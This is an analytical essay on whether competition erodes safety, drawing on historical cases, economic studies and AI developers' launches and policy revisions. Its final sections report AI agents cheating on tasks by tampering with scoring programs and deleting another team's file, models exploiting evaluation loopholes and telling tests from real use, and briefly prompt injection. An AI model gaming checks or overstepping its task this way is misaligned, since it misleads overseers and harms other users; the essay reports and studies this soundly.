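China's Great Leap Forward was far deadlier than either plutonium program, and it also began with a promise to catch up. In November 1957, Mao Zedong announced that China would overtake Britain in steel output within 15 years. The following year the government tried to double output to 10.7 million tonnes. Tens of millions of people left other work to make steel, much of it in small "backyard" furnaces, and about 3 million tonnes of the steel was useless. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to 45 million.

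Rivalry explains China's steel target but little of the famine. China measured itself against Britain, but Britain wasn't racing it, and China would have lost nothing to Britain by taking 30 years to reach the target instead of 15. The damage came from what the government did to meet its targets and from officials' exaggerated reports of the results. Provinces reported a grain harvest of about 375 million tonnes in 1958, when the true figure was nearer 200 million. The state took grain based on these inflated figures and kept exporting it while people starved.

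Li and Yang (2005), in *The Great Leap Forward*, attribute 33% of the collapse in China's grain output to moving labor and other resources from farming to industry, and another 28% to the government taking so much grain that farmers were too hungry to work properly. The shift to industry had some connection to the contest with Britain, since the steel campaign drew workers off the land. The farmers' hunger was mostly due to grain quotas.

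Officials also competed for promotion within the Communist Party. *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura* (Kung and Chen, 2011) found that provinces took more grain when their leaders were alternate members of the party's Central Committee, who still hoped for full membership. Officials who honestly reported a poor harvest risked their careers, so they had reason to exaggerate, which left villagers with less grain. Competition made things worse, but officials were competing for promotion under a government that punished bad news. Without those conditions, foreign rivalry would probably have led only to some poor-quality steel and a missed target.

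### Stolen designs

Hurrying also makes secrets harder to keep. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Its commander, General Leslie Groves, wanted each group to know only what it needed, but the scientists at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bombs, persuaded him that they would work faster if they could discuss problems freely. Groves also accepted Britain's assurances about the scientists it sent. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, as did Theodore Hall, an American physicist who was 18 when the project recruited him.

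The first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the American one. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The spying shortened the American lead and contributed to the fears that led to the Green Run. But slower recruitment might not have stopped Fuchs. British security officers reviewed his case more than once after the war, without the wartime deadline, and he kept his access to secret work until 1949.

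The equivalent target in AI is a model's weights, the numbers that a developer sets during training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) identifies 38 ways to steal them, from bribing staff to breaking into the hardware. Weights have leaked at least once, when Meta gave researchers access to its LLaMA model in 2023 and someone posted it online within about a week. The same year, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of its technology, though the *New York Times* reported that the intruder didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

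Thieves have also targeted chips. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. Ding began copying files in May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT intensified competition between AI companies, so the race that followed can't explain how the theft began. None of these cases involved a foreign government stealing the weights of a frontier model, and they are too few to show that faster developers are less secure. The main reason for concern is that security takes time and restricts what researchers can do, as it did at Los Alamos.

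### Data centers

The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centers would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030, about twice as much as in 2025 and roughly 3% of the world's total. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase. The agency also found that planned projects in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia far exceed what local grids can now support, and it doesn't expect all of them to go ahead.

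A company that doesn't want to wait for the grid can generate its own power. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a working AI supercomputer in 122 days. The local grid couldn't supply enough electricity that quickly, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. It had no air permit for them, and the county health department treated them as temporary equipment that didn't need one. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, counted 35 turbines on the site in spring 2025. That July, the county issued a permit for 15.

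The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, and the nearby neighborhoods already had polluted air. There is disagreement about how much worse the turbines made it. Tests the city commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, told *Time* magazine that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site had risen by 79%. That figure does not show how average levels changed, and neither result measures illness.

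The site also needs cooling water, and the local utility expected it to use about a million gallons a day from the aquifer that supplies the city's drinking water. xAI planned a plant to recycle wastewater for cooling instead, but the computers were running long before the plant could be ready.

Competition with other AI companies is the most likely reason xAI hurried in Memphis, although the company might have wanted its computers quickly anyway. The US government has cited China directly. Its *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 said that American energy capacity had stagnated while China rapidly built up its grid, and recommended exempting more data center projects from detailed environmental review. An executive order issued the same day told agencies to find such exemptions for large data centers. The Interior Department had already cut full reviews of many energy projects from about two years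 to 28 days, citing a national energy emergency.

### How similar are they?

Like Hanford, xAI started operating before the supporting systems were ready, used a temporary solution and left its neighbors to bear some of the harm. But the harm is of a different kind, because nitrogen oxides leave the air within days once a turbine stops, whereas Hanford's tanks will need attention for most of this century. Nothing about a data center's power supply resembles the contamination of the Techa River, where people drank water containing reactor waste.

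Carbon dioxide is the main exception, because it stays in the atmosphere for centuries. If gas plants supplied all the growth in data centers' electricity use to 2030, emitting about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, they would add roughly 200 million tonnes a year, or about half of one percent of the world's emissions from energy. That is a serious addition but a small part of the problem, and cleaner power would reduce it.

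The neighbors of AI sites are also in a much stronger position than Hanford's were. Since 1970, US law has required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects in advance, and the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue over violations. Separate laws cover water pollution and hazardous waste. The Freedom of Information Act helped bring out the details of the Green Run, a release that Hanford's neighbors didn't learn about until 1986. In Memphis, opponents complained about the turbines within months and could photograph them from the air.

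These protections work only if regulators use them in time. An exemption from environmental review removes the study that would have warned people, but leaves the limits on air pollution in place. In Memphis, those limits applied to the turbines only after xAI had been running them for about a year.

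## Do people and firms outside AI cut corners when they compete?

Researchers cannot observe how the United States would have acted without a Soviet rival, but they can put people in an artificial race, or compare firms that have many rivals with similar firms that have few. Most of the studies below find that competition makes people less careful. The main exception is hospital care in England after 2006, where competition seems to have saved lives.

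### An artificial race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also reports an experiment with real people. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who co-wrote the earlier model in which shortcuts spread by imitation, recruited participants online and paired them. Each played a company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 units that round and left the rival with 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

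A winner who had chosen Unsafe in any round risked losing all their earnings from the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing their earnings. The loser of the race did not face this risk.

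Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance: people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their choices in a separate gambling task would predict how often they played Unsafe. The data from 338 participants supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both risk levels. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

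The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.8 (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). If the player was otherwise equally likely to choose either, this would raise the chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 65%.

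The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). But this effect wasn't statistically significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again.

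These findings are exploratory, and researchers who try enough comparisons will find some patterns by chance. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a type of model that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In a model of that type, the coefficient for the rival's last move is only 0.282 (p = 0.057). Copying a rival may also have little to do with racing, because people often copy a partner's last move in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which have no finish line.

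The rules also gave trailing players a reason to choose Unsafe besides catching up. Only winners could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the higher payments for Unsafe at no risk. When the maximum risk was 90%, a player could even earn more by coming second. Over an average game of nine rounds, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect 6.8 units each, allowing for setbacks. A player who chose Safe once and Unsafe from then on would finish half a step behind an always-Unsafe rival and keep 16.6 units. A reckless AI developer in second place might still suffer from its own mistakes.

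A setback never hurt the rival or a bystander, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would risk anyone else's safety. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the higher pay for Unsafe moves.

### Racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish each one first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied 20,434 structures in a public database that scores each one's quality by objective measures, such as the smallest detail the experiment could detect.

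The researchers couldn't observe how much competition each scientist feared, so they used facts known in advance, such as the organism a protein came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Those at the 90th percentile were about 60% more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. They were also finished about two and a half months faster and were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, roughly the difference between an average structure and one at the edge of the bottom quarter.

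Promising proteins may be harder to work on, but that seems to explain only part of the quality gap. Adjusting for protein size, a good predictor of difficulty, shrank the gap by only about a tenth. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to cover as wide a range of proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If difficulty explained the whole gap, these groups should have shown the same one. Their promising structures were also of lower quality, but the gap was 0.4 standard deviations smaller, and they spent slightly longer on promising structures instead of hurrying. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two kinds of team to competition.

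The genomics groups tended to work on simpler proteins, so the comparison isn't perfect. Hill and Stein therefore also ran a survey experiment with scientists in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Scientists who thought they had more competition expected to work faster and run fewer quality checks. This is evidence of cause and effect, although people don't always do what they say they would.

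The damage was mostly wasted money. Other teams later repeated much of the poor work and recovered most of the lost quality, at a typical cost of $120,000 per structure, which was more than it would have cost for the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein estimate the total at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

Scientists also seem to race harder than the stakes justify. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lost a race received 21% fewer citations. Scientists had expected a 59% penalty, according to a *Kellogg Insight* article quoted by iSchools. As with the missile gap, people overestimated the threat they were responding to.

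### Customers who want a lenient inspector

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much to stay on the road. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. Losing a regular customer could cost a garage far more than the test fee of at most $27, because that customer could spend thousands of dollars a year on repairs.

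Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so with each additional rival, roughly one more in every 100 cars that should have failed got through.

Stations in crowded areas might have passed more cars for some innocent reason, such as newer cars or better mechanics. Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's age, model and mileage, and several other results also point to cheating:

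- Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when they had neighbors.
- The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, for which the rules made it easier to pass a car after erasing its fault codes.
- The effect was about four times as strong at stations in their first year, which had few regular customers and a high chance of going out of business.

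Competition between neighboring garages probably explains only a small part of the cheating, since one more garage nearby adds little to the overall rate. Studies of an older type of test estimated that garages in California, Mexico and New York fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

This competition gave drivers what they wanted but harmed the people who breathed the exhaust. When the harm falls on outsiders like this, reducing competition doesn't necessarily help. Germany's three big carmakers agreed to limit the size of the tanks that hold the fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust, because the tanks took up trunk space. With smaller tanks, cars used less fluid and emitted more nitrogen oxides. Without the agreement, one of the companies might have tried to sell a cleaner car.

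### Hospitals under two sets of rules

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried hospital competition twice. In 1991 the government made hospitals compete for contracts, mainly on price. It promoted this competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it. In *Competition and Quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003) used these changes to compare hospitals that had many rivals within 30 minutes' drive with hospitals that had few. They measured quality by the share of heart attack patients who died.

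Competition between hospitals raised death rates. One early estimate suggests that the effect was modest: moving from weak to strong competition raised a hospital's death rate by about a fifth of the normal variation. But Hospital Healthcare reports that the decline in quality more than offset a 7% gain from better technology. Waiting times fell over the same period. Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals facing competition cut back on aspects of quality that nobody was measuring. Buyers could see prices and waiting times but had little information about survival rates.

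In 2006 the NHS started to let patients choose between hospitals and paid each hospital a fixed price per treatment. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2010) compared 162 hospitals before and after the change. Where patients had more hospitals to choose from, they became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. By one estimate, the death rate from heart attacks, which averaged nearly 14%, fell by an extra 0.31 percentage points a year where competition was one standard deviation stronger.

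NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* attributes the result to fixed prices, which meant that patients' choices depended on quality. But the two periods also differed in other ways. In the 1990s, health authorities and family doctors bought care on patients' behalf, and by the late 2000s there was much more published information about hospitals. It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from fixing prices and how much from better information.

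Researchers use heart attack deaths as a sign of how well a hospital is run in general, but people having a heart attack rarely choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them to one nearby. The result therefore makes sense only if hospitals trying to attract patients for planned operations also got better at emergencies.

### When competition improves quality

The four cases differ mainly in what a competitor had to do to win.

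| | What won customers or credit | Who bore the cost of poor quality | Effect of more competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protein structures** | Publishing first | Later researchers, who repeated the work | Lower quality |
| **Emissions tests** | Passing the car | People who breathed the exhaust | More cars passed that should have failed |
| **English hospitals in the 1990s** | Low prices and short waits | Patients | More deaths from heart attacks |
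| **English hospitals after 2006** | Better care | Patients | Fewer deaths |

Economists often expect competition to improve quality when the price is fixed and buyers can see what they are getting. The hospital studies fit this well, but the other two cases show that neither condition is enough. Emissions tests had a fixed price and drivers could see exactly what they were getting, but they didn't want a strict test. Anyone could look up the quality scores of protein structures, yet scientists still hurried because a good score didn't make up for coming second.

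For competition to improve safety, buyers have to be able to judge how safe a product is, and they have to care more about safety than about speed, price or convenience. They are unlikely to care that much if the harm falls on other people. Probably neither condition holds for precautions against rare AI disasters.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines are expert buyers with strong reason to avoid planes that crash. Boeing and its European rival Airbus have competed fiercely for decades while flying has become much safer, so competition in this industry is compatible with safety. The 737 MAX is the best-known case in which competition seems to have compromised safety.

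In December 2010, Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its most popular jet with engines that used less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. When American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, decided to order hundreds of Airbus jets in 2011, Boeing put new engines on the 737 instead, because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane. The new engines were larger and changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the plane had two. A faulty reading led the software to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, and 346 people died.

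The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) followed an 18-month investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX and listed production pressure among its five main themes. It found that the need to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. Boeing also wanted existing 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, an important selling point because airlines that already flew 737s could avoid the cost of retraining their pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if simulator training proved necessary. It therefore had a reason to make the MCAS software seem unimportant, and it left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

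Many other failures contributed to the crashes. Boeing's engineers assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and react within seconds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the plane, let Boeing's employees do much of the checking. FAA managers also overruled their technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Before the first crash, a repair company in Florida supplied Lion Air with a badly calibrated sensor, and the airline's mechanics didn't catch the error. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in that crash.

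Sources also disagree about how much competition with Airbus contributed. Transportation Today's *Reps. DeFazio, Larsen release Boeing 737 MAX report* quotes a statement in which the committee's chair named two sources of pressure, competing with Airbus and delivering "profits for Wall Street". A company can cut costs to please its shareholders even if it has no rival. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* calls the finding of "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo the report's most glaring error, and criticizes the committee for relying too heavily on general newspapers. The committee's majority staff wrote the report, so it isn't a neutral technical investigation like those that follow most air crashes.

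Still, the timing strongly suggests that Boeing chose to update the 737 because of Airbus. Competition also explains why Boeing was so determined to avoid simulator training. It explains less well why Boeing relied on a single sensor. Comparing the two sensors would have cost little, and Boeing added this comparison after the crashes, although a warning that the sensors disagreed might have required extra training. Airbus was also under pressure from Boeing, but the A320neo had no comparable disaster.

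The crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion, and US regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing would have been far better off delaying the plane to fix the software, so the case looks more like a misjudgment of risk than a gamble that made sense for the company. Airlines could compare fuel use, delivery dates and training costs before they ordered, but they couldn't see the flaw in MCAS. The regulator that was supposed to find it had left much of the checking to Boeing.

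## Have AI companies cut safety because of competition?

Competition has led AI companies to release products earlier and to promise less about how they will keep future models safe. It is harder to show that competition has made a released model more dangerous, because companies rarely disclose which tests they decided not to run. The best evidence of competition's effect is how companies changed their conduct and written policies as rivals appeared or caught up. Over the same years, many also adopted safety practices that hardly existed in 2022.

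### The chatbot launches of 2023

Google had built a chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 but had not released it to the general public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Soon afterwards, CNBC reported that Google's leaders had told staff the company had to move more cautiously than a start-up because it had more reputation to lose. In January 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Google now planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February, and Microsoft launched a Bing chatbot, based on an OpenAI model, the next day.

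Both companies were soon embarrassed. A Google advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope. Bing's chatbot wrote threats to some users and declarations of love to a *New York Times* reporter. People in a trial in India had complained of similar behavior in late 2022. Ten days after launching the chatbot, Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges. It said that long conversations confused the model and that the company needed public use to find such problems.

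Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees who tried Bard had asked the company not to release it, and that the head of its AI governance team had overruled reviewers who thought the chatbot wasn't ready. She replied that she had passed their concerns to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards.

Google's case meets all three tests of causation fairly well. The company had held back a similar product when it had no such rival, changed course within weeks of ChatGPT's success, and had been more careful when it thought it was ahead. Its earlier caution may have been partly commercial, though, since a chatbot that made things up could have damaged its search business. Microsoft was the challenger in search, so its behavior can't be compared with an earlier period when it was ahead. But the *New York Times* quoted an internal email in which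 a Microsoft executive called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. The harm in both cases was minor, and neither launch is strong evidence of how the companies would treat a model that could cause a disaster.

### Less time for testing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months testing and adjusting it before releasing it. In May 2024 it launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The *Washington Post* later reported that the safety team had squeezed its tests into one week. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers now had only days to examine new models, and that people familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI said it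 had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", but he didn't say that it would test them less.

It is less clear whether OpenAI took risks it would otherwise have refused, because GPT-4 is a poor baseline for how long testing should take. It was a large advance on earlier models, and OpenAI had to invent many of the tests. Later models came out more often and differed less from one another, so each might reasonably need less time. But Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A few days of testing may therefore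 provide less assurance than it would have in 2022, even with better tools. OpenAI's lead shrank over the same period, which fits the idea that a shorter lead makes a company less careful, but automated testing also improved, which could explain the shorter testing too.

Some companies also released models before publishing the documents that describe how they had tested them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of the model's abilities and risks, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published a model card in August. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand. When a report is late, people use the model before outsiders can check the tests, even if the company ran them on time. Competition is a plausible reason for the delays, though a company without rivals might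 also put off publishing documents that few customers read.

### Permission to lower safeguards

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI expressed concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the company's commitment to stop competing and help if a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first.

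In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks, to say that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

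The reasoning is strongest for misuse. If a criminal can already get instructions for a weapon from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to provide them. The reasoning is weaker for loss of control, because a second badly controlled system could cause its own disaster. Abraham and colleagues' model also leaves out this possibility. Even for misuse, criminals could still use a second unguarded model if the rival repaired its safeguards.

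The clause is designed as a response to rivals, but it only permits OpenAI to lower a safeguard. Other companies can also read the clause, and a developer that expects OpenAI to relax its requirements has one less reason to keep its own. This could start a race to the bottom even if no company wants one.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

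Anthropic gave up that unconditional commitment in February 2026. An executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

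Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. It said that some of the most demanding safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. RAND had reported that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and put competitiveness first, and that it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that it was high. A longer laboratory trial that Anthropic supported had ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

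Competition also plays a part in these reasons. Without rivals, a company could delay without falling behind. It could wait until a security standard that is now impossible became possible to meet, and it could finish a slow laboratory trial before building the next model.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that the company had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. This makes the reversal smaller, but it also means that Anthropic's caution depended on its rivals from the start.

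Three commitments in the current policy depend on what competitors do. Two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or that would help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| **It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will** | To delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
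| **It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case** | To match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and to delay if necessary |
| **It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost** | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first commitment closely resembles the equilibrium in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which the leader pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. The second matches how a player in a stag hunt should behave, which is to be careful if everyone else is. But Anthropic needs strong evidence about all of its competitors, so one secretive company would release it from the promise. Anthropic has not committed to delay if its rivals are close behind and careless, which is the situation that worries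 people most. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the table doesn't cover.

Anthropic's revision is therefore the clearest documented case of competition weakening a safety standard. The company set the standard itself, named its competitors as a reason for changing it, and wrote in advance that it would be more careful if it had a lead over them. But the revision weakened a promise about future models, which doesn't show that any model Anthropic has released is less safe.

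Anthropic's argument for the change also has the weakness that every company can use it, since each can believe that it is more responsible than whoever would replace it at the front. Unilateral restraint may also achieve more than Anthropic suggests. It reduces the danger in Gan's model, although that model doesn't include the loss of influence that Anthropic fears.

Anthropic has loosened other requirements without mentioning competitors. In October 2024 it doubled the maximum interval between comprehensive assessments to six months, because the shorter interval had favored frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its "ASL-3" security standard to a model, it stopped requiring that standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It explained that stolen models weren't the main danger at that level of capability. The timing suggests that a launch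 schedule may have influenced the second change, but a company may hurry a launch for reasons other than competition.

### Copying stricter practices

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that competition can also raise standards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which mainly proposes legislation to slow AI development, gives an example from hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always "become much more interested" in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

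This account comes from an executive whose company benefits from it, and Amodei gives no figures. But the mechanism is plausible, because AI researchers are scarce and can judge a company's safety work far better than most customers can. Amodei also concedes that commercial pressure toward a race to the bottom is "very real". He acknowledges that a leading company has more power to raise other companies' standards, but speeds up the whole field by being ahead.

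The spread of safety frameworks is the best-known example of competition encouraging safety. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own. OpenAI published its first version in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Rivalry was only one of the causes. The British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and Google DeepMind released its framework days before another summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to produce frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since made some of these practices compulsory.

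Safeguards have also improved. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic developed classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. These are separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. Some other companies have introduced similar classifiers. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models that year, though Felstead argues that fear of antitrust law may discourage this kind of cooperation.

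Companies have sometimes given up sales by holding a model back. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude in 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to a limited group of organizations so they could fix their systems first. Both decisions show that competition doesn't force a company to release everything it builds. The first also fits the third test of causation, because Anthropic was more cautious while it thought it was ahead.

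Whether rivals copy a safety measure seems to depend largely on its cost. Anthropic found that it could adopt its ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, and others followed with similar measures. It expected the later levels to be much harder to meet alone, and it stopped promising to meet those unconditionally. It also promises to try to match a rival's better safeguard only if it can do so at comparable cost (see the table above). A race to the top can spread classifiers and published reports, but it is less able to spread a pause, because pausing costs the company that goes first much more.

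The 2026 revision also made some requirements stricter. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and outside experts must review them in certain circumstances. About once a year, an independent reviewer checks whether the company followed its own procedures. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, such as keeping complete records of its critical AI development work, and grades its own progress. These measures provide more information about whether the company should stop, but they replaced its promise to do so.

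### Which companies' agents cheat?

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. These are nine of the results:

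| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| **GPT-6.2 Sol** | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Claude Opus 5.5** | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Neon** | Google | 8.0% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| **Gemini 4 Hydrogen** | Google | 18.6% |
| **Grok 4.7** | xAI | 50.9% |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | Google | 62.8% |

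Small differences may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is much too large to be due to chance.

The results only partly support the view that companies trying to catch up are the least safe. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, while Grok 4.7 cheated in about half of its runs. But Google's models are spread over most of the range, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Google faced much the same rivals with both models, so its position in the race can't explain the difference. Flash models are Google's faster, cheaper ones, so price or size may matter, as may the newer training methods behind Gemini 4. At Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5, and there is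 no sign that competition had eased in between.

The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. But attackers seeking help with biological weapons succeeded in 6.2% of single attempts on Google's Gemini 4 Neon, compared with 2.9% on GPT-6.2 Astra.

None of these results shows why a company's models behave as they do. A leading company may have safer models because it faces less pressure, because it has more money for safety work, or because the skills that make a model capable also help make it reliable. Customers also notice cheating, so competition should encourage companies to fix it. The results are less informative about rare failures that no customer would see.

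Gray Swan funds its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures cheating separately in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using an AI monitor to read each model's reasoning and actions. The institute warns that the monitor may miss some cases, so the reported figures are lower bounds.

### What experts expect

Many experts expect competition to make AI more dangerous, but their forecasts can't establish what companies have already done. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Of the 24 risks they rated, competitive dynamics tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest expected severity over the next five years, at 3.49 out of 5.

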